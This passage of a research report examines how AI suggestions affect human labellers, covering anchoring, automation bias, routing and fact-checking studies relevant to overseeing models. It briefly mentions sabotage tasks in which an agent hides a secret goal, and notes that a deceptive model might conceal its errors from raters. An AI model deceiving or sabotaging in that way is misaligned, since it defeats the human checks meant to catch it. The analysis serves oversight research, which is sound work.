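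Committees were right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with Top-N and 64.5% with subtask delegation. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% and Gemini on about 63.4%. Help changed overall committee accuracy little, but it had large effects in opposite directions depending on whether the model was right. Top-N raised committee accuracy by 7.3 points on items Sonnet got right and lowered it from 36.7% to 20.6% on items Sonnet got wrong. Subtask delegation raised it by 11.5 points on items Gemini got right and lowered it from 36.2% to 21.8% on items Gemini got wrong.

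In the formula, these give

- Top-N: 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points
- Subtask delegation: 0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4 = 7.3 − 5.3 = +2.0 points

which match the changes in overall accuracy.

With the same effects on raters, Top-N would have broken even with a model that was right 69% of the time, and subtask delegation with one that was right 56% of the time. Model accuracy was near 65% partly because Shi and colleagues wanted tasks with room for improvement and left out any on which a screening model scored 70% or more. Assistance could look much better on easier tasks or with a stronger model, but Δ1 and Δ0 would probably change too, since raters may defer more to an assistant that is usually right.

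### From accuracies to odds

Shi and colleagues don't report how often the assisted label was right when it differed from the unassisted one, but their accuracies allow an estimate. If help only ever moves committees towards the model's answer, every change is a gain when the model was right and a loss when it was wrong. For Top-N, this gives a g of 4.8% and an l of 5.6%, so the assisted label is right in 46% of conflicts. For subtask delegation, g is 7.3% and l is 5.3%, so it is right in 58%.

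These percentages are too far from 50% because they ignore the random variation that occurs even when raters work under the same conditions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI replies after three days, without AI help, and preferred the same reply only 68.0% of the time. Committees of three judging facts should be more consistent than individuals stating preferences, but random variation is certain to cause some disagreements between committees.

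Random conflicts between equally accurate committees are as likely to be gains as losses. They increase g + l without changing g − l, so they move the odds towards 50%. The last row of the table covers the case where these conflicts add gains on 10% of items and losses on another 10%.

| | Top-N with Sonnet | Subtask delegation with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy, a | 65.3% | about 63.4% |
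| Rise where the model is right, Δ1 | 7.3 points | 11.5 points |
| Fall where the model is wrong, Δ0 | 16.1 points | 14.4 points |
| Net change in accuracy | −0.8 points | +2.0 points |
| Conflicts won by the assisted label, if help only moves raters towards the model | 46% | 58% |
| The same, with random conflicts added | 49% | 53% |

The changes in accuracy require at least the number of conflicts in the second-last row, and the number of errors in each condition limits how many more there could be. The assisted label's true share must therefore be between 46% and 49% for Top-N and between 52% and 58% for subtask delegation.

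Sampling error also makes these results less certain. If the labels conflicted on 30% of items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.9 points, even if all items were independent. The Top-N result is therefore compatible with no difference in accuracy, though subtask delegation's advantage is probably larger than chance would explain.

These pooled figures alone give a developer almost no reason to prefer either label, but the individual datasets do. On the 240 search questions held back for testing, committees were right 80.4% of the time without help and 53.3% with Top-N. Even if the two committees were never wrong on the same question, the assisted label could have been right in at most 30% of conflicts. On the 58 fairness questions held back for testing, accuracy was 37.9% without help, 69.0% with Top-N and 72.4% with subtask delegation, so the assisted label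 was right in at least two-thirds of conflicts with either method. Fifty-eight questions is a small sample, but the differences on both datasets are far larger than the pooled ones, so the odds are worth calculating separately for each kind of task.

Assistance can also lead raters away from the model's answer. In one search question, raters had to name the Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. One of three unassisted raters found the answer, Nicolas Winding Refn. Gemini also got it right, but under the subtask method, the assisted raters saw a series of smaller questions instead of Gemini's final answer. Each of the three started from a different pre-filled fact and ended with a different wrong director.

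The calculation also changes if a project has one rater per item instead of a committee. With the eight datasets weighted equally, subtask delegation raised individual raters' accuracy by 17.5 points where Gemini was right and lowered it by 10.8 where Gemini was wrong. Top-N raised it by 10.7 and lowered it by 12.6. This is a better balance than for committees, perhaps because a committee already outvotes many of the mistakes that assistance would prevent. Some of the difference may also come from weighting the datasets differently.

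*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same line of research, had a more favourable result. Raters saw a model's two most likely answers on items where the model had low confidence, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The rise was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. With a = 37.7%, the formula gives 6.6 + 3.3, or 9.9 points, and the assisted label must have been right in at least 57% of the conflicts where one label was right. The raters got few of these items right without help, which probably helps explain why their accuracy did not fall where the model was wrong.

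### How far the comparison can be trusted

Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational. They ran the three conditions in separate online studies, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. Within a dataset, each person worked under only one condition, so the groups could have differed in skill or effort. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people supplied the unassisted labels for the 640 household-robot items, while 43 people labelled them with subtask delegation. A few unusually careful people among the 11 could have made assistance look harmful.

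Another problem with a, Δ1 and Δ0 is that Shi and colleagues sorted items by whether the model's separate benchmark answer was right, and that answer was not always the advice raters saw. On the search and cultural questions, which make up 39% of all items, the benchmarked models could search the web but the assistants could not. A rater might therefore have followed bad advice on an item that counts as "model right". The mismatch does not affect the overall accuracies, but it makes the split between helpful and harmful advice less reliable, and it may help explain why Top-N did so badly on search questions.

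Some reference labels are also less reliable than others. For the 800 pairs of replies, the reference is the preference of the person who had the original conversation. The raters did not see the earlier turns of that conversation, so they could judge sensibly and still be marked wrong. When Shi and colleagues read some of the items on which help had the largest effects, they also found a sabotage label that seemed to record whether the agent's hidden task had succeeded rather than whether the agent had behaved suspiciously.

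A developer can avoid most of these problems by assigning raters at random and recording exactly what each one saw, but the sample of conflicts with reference labels has to be fairly large. If the assisted label wins 58 of 100 such conflicts, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 68%, which includes an even split. At the same win rate, it takes about 150 conflicts for the interval to exclude 50%.

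### Does overriding the assistant show that the rater knows better?

A rater who has seen the assistant's answer and rejected it seems to deserve extra weight. Most people find it easier to agree, so a rater who disagrees presumably has a reason. If so, assisted raters who disagree with the assistant should be right more often than unassisted raters who do.

Among items where either the committee or Sonnet was right, but not both, the unassisted committee was right 45% of the time (12.7% of all items against 15.5%). The accuracies above imply that this share fell to about 40% when committees used Top-N. With subtask delegation and Gemini, it rose from 48% without help to about 54% with it. So a committee's disagreement with the model became slightly weaker evidence that the committee was right under Top-N, and slightly stronger evidence under subtask delegation. Shi and colleagues tested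 each method with only one model, so the difference could be due to either the method or the model.

This tests the intuition only loosely, because top-N raters didn't know which candidate the model favoured, and many may not have realised they were overriding anything. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. It reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnoses, deepfake videos and news headlines. People in these studies saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 77% of the time.

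The recommendation contradicted people's own judgment and was right in 21% of cases, and contradicted it and was wrong in 13%. Before they responded to the advice, people who disagreed with it were therefore right 13 times out of 34, or 38%. They kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong and in 66% of those where it was right. The odds that someone who held out was right are then

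(13/21) × (0.80/0.66) ≈ 0.75,

which is a probability of about 43%. Resisting the advice was evidence of being right, as the intuition suggests, but it raised the probability by only 5 points. People who held out were still more likely to be wrong than right. They mostly kept their answers whether or not the AI was right, so their persistence carried little information.

The same rates can be used to estimate how often people who switched to the advised answer were right. People adopted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, so answers changed from wrong to right in about 7.1% of all cases and from right to wrong in 2.6%. The changed answer was right in about 73% of those conflicts. This is only an estimate, since some of the datasets had different people with and without advice, and Berger and colleagues had to infer the adoption rates by comparing the groups.

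### Why routing recovered so little

If neither kind of label is reliably better, a developer might hope to choose the better one for each item. Researchers have mostly studied this as routing between a human and a model. Shi and colleagues found that unassisted committees were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items. A perfect router, which picks a right answer whenever either source has one, would therefore score 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

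Routing rules did not achieve most of that gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method and human–model pairing. Even when they picked for each combination the routing rule that did best on the test items, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. In one of the pairings that did better, choosing between Sonnet and unassisted committees by confidence raised accuracy on the test items from 67.0% to 67.9%, but a perfect router would have reached 79.1%. Similarly, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that routing added 0.4 points to the model's 68.9%.

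Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. If we pick one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong ones at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement within a human committee. On the deception tasks that Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

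Items on which a model has low confidence tend to be hard for people too, so even a good sign that the model is wrong isn't a sign that the human is right. On the low-confidence items that Xu, Dahmani and colleagues selected, the model was right 37.7% of the time and unassisted people only 28.4%, so giving these items to people would have lowered accuracy.

Many of the most useful human corrections are on items where the model is consistently wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer five times looks certain, and a router that relies on consistency will keep that answer. On the robot, deception and sabotage tasks, about 59% of the available human corrections were missed both by the consistency router and by two routers that asked another language model who should answer.

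Routers that chose the human label more often also replaced more of the model's correct labels. With Sonnet, one fitted rule chose the human label on 83 more items than simply comparing confidence did. This corrected 17 of the model's errors and introduced 16 new ones. With Gemini, the same kind of rule always chose the model's label, so it made none of the 418 available corrections.

Other clues sometimes predict which label is right much better than confidence does. The cultural questions ask raters to mark each of several answers true or false, and nearly all have exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked more than one answer true, there were 96 items where only the unassisted committees were right and 23 where only Sonnet was. When Sonnet marked exactly one answer true, only Sonnet was right on 133 items and only the committees on 20. Using the human answer only when Sonnet marked more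 than one answer true would have raised Sonnet's accuracy on this dataset by about 6 points. But that rule depends on a quirk of the dataset, and Shi and colleagues noticed the pattern only after seeing the answers.

Choosing between assisted and unassisted labels presents the same difficulty. Choosing perfectly would beat the better of the two by the smaller of g and l, which is at least 4.8 points for Top-N and 5.3 for subtask delegation. But this would require knowing which conflicts are gains, and a rater's confidence may be an even poorer guide after AI help. Raters who used subtask delegation reported higher confidence, so a router that compared their confidence with the model's chose their answers more often. The combined answers were 0.5 points less accurate than those from routing between Gemini and unassisted raters, though the difference could be due to chance.

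## When an assisted label mostly repeats the model's answer

When a rater's label matches the assistant's suggestion, the rater may have checked the suggestion and agreed with it, or may have just copied it. Copying doesn't make labels worse if the assistant is good enough, but a copied label adds no information beyond the model's answer. A developer who counts it as an independent human check will overestimate how much checking took place.

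### Learning, anchoring and two related biases

Anchoring is easiest to define exactly when the answer is a number. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, an AI system predicts 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. Researchers measure this movement with the weight of advice,

w = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate),

which is 0.5 here. It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

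Some movement is justified, because advice is evidence. If the rater's errors and the assistant's are unrelated, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate weight is

w* = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_a²),

where σ_r and σ_a are the typical sizes of the rater's and the assistant's errors. Two equally good judges should meet in the middle. If the rater's errors are typically twice as large as the assistant's, w* is 0.8, and a rater who moves only halfway is making too little use of the advice. Anchoring is the part of w that exceeds w*. When Tversky and Kahneman introduced the idea in 1974, they showed people irrelevant anchors, so w* was zero and any movement at all was bias. An AI suggestion is rarely irrelevant, so movement towards it proves much less.

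Studies of AI help don't always make this distinction. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour-cell percentages alone and then, two weeks later, with AI predictions. The predictions influenced the final estimates almost as much as the experts' own earlier estimates did, and Rosbach and colleagues take this as confirmation of anchoring. But they also say that giving independent advice a weight of one half is generally rational, and the experts became more accurate overall. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, which could also be reasonable if hurried experts trust their own estimates less.

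For a yes-or-no label, how far a rater should move toward the assistant's answer depends on the assistant's record. If the assistant is right 75% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the rater's, the rater should triple the odds they give to its answer. A rater who was 60% sure of the opposite answer should switch (odds of 2 to 3 become 2 to 1), but one who was 80% sure should not (1 to 4 becomes 3 to 4). A rater who knows nothing about the subject should follow the assistant every time, and will be wrong whenever it is. Guessing would have avoided half of those errors, so some of them are over-reliance, even though no bias is involved.

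Two other biases concern how people treat evidence. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) define automation bias as a tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. People can then accept a wrong suggestion, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, and an assistant's answer can supply that belief.

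In the backup example, the assistant's summary mentions a second copy of the customer data. A rater has learned something from the summary if they trust it because such summaries have nearly always been accurate. The rater shows automation bias if they open the log, see that the second copy failed and still mark the plan safe, and confirmation bias if they search the log only for lines that mention a successful copy.

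### Testing right and wrong suggestions separately

Splitting the items by whether the assistant is right, as above, can also show whether raters are learning or copying. Suppose raters switch to the assistant's answer at the same rate c whether or not it is right. If u1 is their unassisted accuracy where the assistant is right and u0 their unassisted accuracy where it is wrong, assistance raises accuracy by c(1 − u1) where the assistant is right and lowers it by c·u0 where it is wrong. We can therefore estimate the switching rate in each group by dividing the rise by 1 − u1 and the fall by u0. If the two rates are equal, raters are following good and bad suggestions alike. If the rate is higher where the assistant is right, raters can tell good suggestions from bad to some extent.

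The committees that Shi and colleagues studied did poorly by this measure when the model gave them a list of candidate answers. The list removed about 31% of their errors where the model was right, but also 44% of their right answers where it was wrong. When the model instead split the task into smaller questions, the figures were 52% and 40%. Committee votes distort these rates somewhat, and people's right answers may be less secure to begin with on items the model gets wrong, but the candidate lists clearly didn't help people recognise the model's mistakes.

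The test needs an unassisted group for comparison. Xu and colleagues report that on items the model got wrong, assisted raters adopted its answer more often than not, but they were no less accurate on those items than people working alone. Counting only how often raters followed bad advice would have exaggerated the harm.

The test also needs both items the AI got right and items it got wrong. A rater who rejects every suggestion will never follow a wrong one, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends measuring both how well people catch AI errors and how well they leave correct output alone. It also cites an experiment in which an AI system's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. Those explanations would have looked helpful in a test that used only right recommendations.

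The measured benefit of assistance also depends on whose labels count as correct. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI classifier. Measured against the labels in a public database, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the classifier's help. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the images independently and found 23 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. The classifier was trained on the same database, so it may have repeated the database's errors, and students who copied those errors would have been marked correct. The panel's labels may also be wrong, since its members often disagreed before they discussed the images.

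### When suggestions shape the answer key

Subjective labels may have no reference label to check against, so researchers can only measure how much suggestions change people's labels. Schroeder and colleagues did this with 410 crowdworkers. Their main dataset was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, which raters tagged with any of 20 themes, such as "Family & Friends" as an influence on someone's decision. A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's tags as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted. Five people tagged each excerpt in each condition.

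The control group chose only 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had suggested, counting a tag as chosen if at least three of the five raters picked it. The assisted groups chose 81 to 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Full agreement among the five raters also rose from 8% to 38% when tags were highlighted. Telling people that the tags came from AI didn't noticeably change how helpful they found the tags. Assisted raters felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they were no faster and did no better on questions that checked basic understanding.

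Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1, which combines the share of the model's tags that appear in the reference labels with the share of the reference tags that the model found. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both comparisons. When they repeated the experiment with Llama, another language model, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

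This way of grading is circular, because the model's answers influenced the labels it is graded against. Suppose a model is right on 60% of items, and reviewers accept all of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. Measured against the reviewed labels, it will score 80%. A worse model, right on only 50% of items, will score higher, at 90%, if its mistakes are convincing enough that reviewers accept 80% of them. A rival model whose answers weren't used in the review would be at a disadvantage against both. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that careful evaluators avoid this problem, but they expect it to become more common as people build systems in which a human just approves a model's output.

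Part of the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 could still be genuine. If the suggestions reminded raters of themes they had missed, the unassisted labels made GPT-4 look less accurate than it was. Without an expert reference, the experiment can't show how much of the rise came from raters correcting their labels and how much from copying the suggestions, but it does show that the choice of labels can change a study's conclusions. The unassisted majority found only four excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while the majority of raters who saw listed tags found 19. An analyst could reasonably call this motive rare using the first count and fairly common using the second.

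Experts' labels can shift just as far toward the model's. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign 20 topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also worked faster with suggestions, by 133.5%. In an earlier task, two experts who had seen GPT-4's list of topics produced a joint list of 12, mostly by grouping or removing its suggestions, while the two who hadn't seen it produced 27. The final list, agreed by all four, included five topics that GPT-4 had missed. The experts firmly defended one of these, policing and surveillance, although it took up little of the interviews.

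The averages hide large differences among the four experts. One expert's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 29.0% without suggestions to 84.4% with them, while another's rose only from 59.6% to 62.2%. Yet the second expert sped up the most, from 87 to 330 words a minute. These comparisons involve different transcripts, so they are weak evidence about any one person, but they are a reason not to treat speed as a sign of copying.

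### Checking a model that is usually right

In AI oversight, raters often know that the model they are checking is usually right. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies of this situation. In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. People first gave a probability for each answer on their own, then questioned a language model for as long as they liked and gave new probabilities. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it had chosen the right answer to exactly three of each person's four questions.

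The conversation raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's original answer. They answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, or 37.5%, which is worse than guessing. Their overall accuracy implies that they were right on about 82% of the other questions. The 72 correct answers overstate how well people resisted bad advice, because in 20 of those cases the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in the model's answers or worked out the answer by approaching the question in different ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that a more consistent or deceptive model might not reveal its errors in this way.

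Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, which was not a significant difference. They did better than the other half on the questions the model got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance.

The size of the shifts suggests why. If a model is right 75% of the time, seeing its answer justifies multiplying the odds of that answer by 3. People who hadn't read the arguments multiplied them by about 5 on average, and people who had read them by about 2.9. This benchmark is rough, because participants didn't know the exact accuracy and the model's explanations could justify larger or smaller shifts on particular questions. Still, the arguments seem to have reduced people's tendency to move too far towards the model's answer. However, the people who read them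 gave less accurate probabilities overall.

In Study 2, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects and could check GPT-4's answers much more thoroughly. They read GPT-4's written answer to each question, which was again right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. One group also received a GPT-4-written list of points to check. Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. The list seemed to lower accuracy slightly in the first wave of the study but made no difference in the second, when people earned $15 for every right answer.

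Doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest people may have found support for some of the claims in the answer and become surer of its conclusion. That is plausible, but web searches may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 gets wrong. To separate these explanations, a study would need a large group who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer.

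Only ten people in Study 2 worked without AI help. They averaged 73%, almost exactly the same as the assisted groups, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 assisted participants, while two others scored 50% and 58%. If that pattern held in a larger randomised study, it would suggest that seeing the model's answer moves both strong and weak researchers towards the model's own accuracy. An unassisted label from someone with a good record could then deserve more trust than the group averages alone would justify.

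In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a language model did better than either unassisted people or the model alone on tests of factual knowledge and reading comprehension. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the factual test, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who answered wrongly. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Reading comprehension showed no such difference.

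Many people on the factual test may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can work well without any skill at spotting the model's mistakes. If someone knows 40% of the answers and the model is right on 65% of the rest, they will get 79% right. But if the model already correctly answers every question the person can, the strategy does no better than the model alone. The message counts are weak evidence for this explanation, since harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more errors. Still, the strategy would explain why the advantage disappeared in Study 1, where few people knew the answers beforehand.

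### Studies that found less harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so we should expect some studies to find little of it. An early example is *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), in which 21 students classified tweets about government measures as supportive, critical, neutral or unrelated. A third got no suggestions, a third got suggestions from a fixed model, and a third got them from a model that kept learning from their answers. Accuracy was 71% without suggestions, 91% with the fixed model and 83% with the one that kept learning. The students didn't become more willing to accept suggestions over time; with the fixed model, they accepted 73% in the first round and 72%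 in the second. Beck and colleagues conclude that the students remained critical of the suggestions.

The gain in accuracy is real, but the study hardly tested what happens when the assistant is wrong. The 60 scored tweets came from the 200 expert-labelled tweets that the researchers had used to train the model. Its suggestions were right on 97% of the scored tweets, but only 68% of tweets held back from training, so only about two scored tweets had a wrong suggestion. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored 97%. Students accepted suggestions at a steady rate, which shows that their trust didn't grow, but that trust could have been too high from the start. They did correct many suggestions on other tweets, often with good reason. For instance, the model treated a tweet about Naomi Campbell's protective suit as a comment on government measures. But those other tweets had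 no expert labels, so we can't tell how many wrong suggestions the students accepted.

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) reports a more recent pilot study in which 18 people marked where events began and ended in surveillance-style video clips and labelled them as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five clips from scratch and five with suggested segments. Suggestions cut the average time by 23%, but people left only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged. They moved the boundaries of 65% and relabelled half. The variety of labels stayed nearly the same. This is probably the best evidence here that people can use suggestions as a starting point without simply accepting them.

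The assisted labels may still have been anchored to the model's suggestions, though. People never deleted a suggested segment, so they may have relied on the model for where the events were. Assisted and unassisted labels matched the consensus for each clip about equally well, at 0.64 and 0.63 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the consensus combined all six people's labels for the clip, including the assisted ones, so if suggestions had pulled those labels towards the model, the consensus would have moved too. A consensus built only from unassisted labels would have been a better check for that movement, although it still wouldn't have shown which labels were right. Gutiérrez and colleagues call the consensus a diagnostic, not ground truth.

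### Does movement towards the model mean contamination?

It is tempting to conclude from the tagging studies that AI suggestions contaminate human labels. Choi and colleagues argue that only the suggestions had changed, so the suggestions must have caused the closer agreement with GPT-4, and the experts were therefore "anchored to and biased by" them. Written out in full, the argument needs another premise:

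- P1: Raters agree with the model more often when they see its suggestions.
- P2: The suggestions cause the difference.
- P3: The unassisted labels were closer to what the label is meant to measure.
- Conclusion: The suggestions made the labels worse.

The experiments support P1 and P2 well, but both would also be true if the assistant were useful. Whether copying the model improves labels depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with an unassisted rater. Raters who copy it blindly will improve their labels if it is right in 70% of those cases and make them worse if it is right in 30%. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Schroeder and colleagues measured this rate.

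P3 is doubtful for a task like tagging, where the easiest mistake is to miss something. Suppose an excerpt mentions a theme, and each unassisted rater has a 40% chance of noticing it. At least three of five raters will then tag it only 32% of the time. If a suggestion raises each rater's chance to 80%, the majority will tag it 94% of the time. A correct suggestion that reminds raters of a theme they missed could therefore produce a jump as large as the one Schroeder and colleagues found, but so could a wrong suggestion that raters accepted at the same rate. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) gives an example of such a reminder. Its annotators labelled what short texts reveal about the speaker and saw a model's labels only after making their own. An expert who reviewed the disagreements found that the model had correctly identified some cases that people had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that something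 "doesn't look vegetarian".

Some signs also favour P3. GPT-4 and the unassisted crowd agreed very little on the tag "Health Education & Support" (F1 of 0.20), and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the model may have interpreted the tag differently from people. If so, its suggestions replaced people's meaning of the tag with another. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the crowd, which could mean that both detected what people missed or that both misinterpreted the tags in the same way.

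Researchers can make P3 true by planting wrong suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, and 12 of the 40 AI suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Wrong suggestions can therefore badly mislead even experts. But a developer can't use the experiment to work out how much harm a working assistant does, because that depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how convincing its own mistakes are.

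P3 is true almost by definition if the label is meant to show how people react to a reply without commentary. If the label concerns a fact or a rule, P3 needs evidence. The model's average accuracy isn't enough, because raters might move towards its answers mostly on the items it gets wrong. A developer can test P3 directly by sampling items where the two labels differ and asking a qualified judge to choose between them without knowing which one had AI help. The community workers who wrote the list of themes would be good judges for the New York conversations, because they know what they meant by each theme.

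## Showing raters evidence or showing them the answer

Two assisted raters may have seen very different things. For the plan to delete a folder of backups, one assistant might show the rater the lines of the agent's log that mention a second copy, while another just reports that the plan is safe. Both raters give assisted labels, but only the first has evidence to check. The talk *Scalable Oversight* describes this difference as how "leading" a presentation is. In their fact-checking study at the 2026 FAccT conference, Jain and colleagues tested the difference by varying how much of one assistant's work raters saw.

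### Sending the hardest items to people

The items were 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority judgment became the reference label.

Jain and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the sentences in steps. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the sentence. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict as the model's answer. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, and this share matched its accuracy fairly well.

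The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of unassisted online raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the model's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was only 1.6 points because the raters' 10.8-point advantage applied to just 14.6% of the sentences.

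Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be a little smaller. Routing still did better here than in the studies by Shi and colleagues and Xu and colleagues. Where the model's confidence was low, people in this study did better than the model, whereas people in the study by Xu and colleagues did worse than it.

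### Ten conditions on the same sentences

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, then judged sentences on which the model had fairly low confidence. One group had no help. The other nine saw one of these:

- search results only
- search results and the quotations the model had selected
- search results, quotations and the model's reasoning, in four versions: with its verdicts, with its confidence, with both, or with neither
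- the model's overall verdict, either alone or with its confidence
- two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts.

On the 280 hardest sentences, individual raters were right 67.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with search results and quotations. (Jain and colleagues also give the unassisted figure as 69.3% in one place, but only 67.3% fits their breakdown by whether the model was right.) Raters who saw search results alone scored 68.7%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the model choosing what raters read. No other form of help significantly changed overall accuracy.

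Quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, which could be chance but is no sign of harm. Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdicts did best where the model was right, at 86%. But they scored only 69.8% overall, so they must have been right only about 45% of the time where it was wrong.

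These figures also show how useful a label is to a developer who knows the model's verdict. The last two columns of the table combine each group's accuracies with the model's 60.5% accuracy, counting every answer as either agreeing or disagreeing with the model.

| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong | Label right if it agrees with the model | Label right if it disagrees |
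|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 74% | 58% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 77% | 67% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 71% | 68% |

Raters' agreement with the model is least informative when they have seen its verdict. Disagreement from raters who saw the verdict is about as informative as disagreement from those who saw only quotations, and considerably more informative than disagreement from unassisted raters. But raters who saw the verdict disagreed too rarely, correctly contradicting the model on about 18% of the sentences, compared with 25% for those who saw only quotations.

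In the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people who rejected advice were right only about 43% of the time. Most of the difference comes from the assistants' accuracy, which was 77% in those studies but only 60.5% for this assistant on the hard sentences. A developer therefore can't give a rater's decision to override the AI the same weight everywhere.

The assistant's accuracy also affects which kind of help is best. If raters responded to the assistant in the same way whatever its accuracy, showing them its reasoning and verdicts would produce better labels than showing them quotations alone once it was right on more than about 74% of items. Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of help beat quotations where the model's confidence was higher. But on those items the model was more accurate than the people it assisted, so a developer who only wanted accuracy could have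 used its answers directly.

The evidence that quotations help is weaker than the evidence that verdicts with reasoning can harm. The improvement from quotations had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group. If none of the nine forms of help had an effect, at least one would still look this different from no help about one time in five. Raters who saw only quotations also weren't significantly more accurate overall than raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts as well. The harm on sentences the model got wrong had a p-value below 0.001, which makes it much harder to attribute to chance.

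It is less clear which part of the model's output lowers accuracy. When the model was wrong, a verdict with a confidence score lowered raters' accuracy significantly (p = 0.042), but a verdict alone did not (p ≥ 0.054). With p-values this close, the difference is not good evidence that a verdict alone is harmless.

Paying raters for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance on the model. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences the model got wrong, unassisted raters were 67.1% accurate with the bonus and 61.4% without it. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus. The bonus gave them a good reason to be careful, though carelessness may still explain some over-reliance.

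### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues next collected enough labels from raters shown quotations to take majority votes, and used those votes for the low-confidence sentences. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 89.3% when those sentences went to unassisted people.

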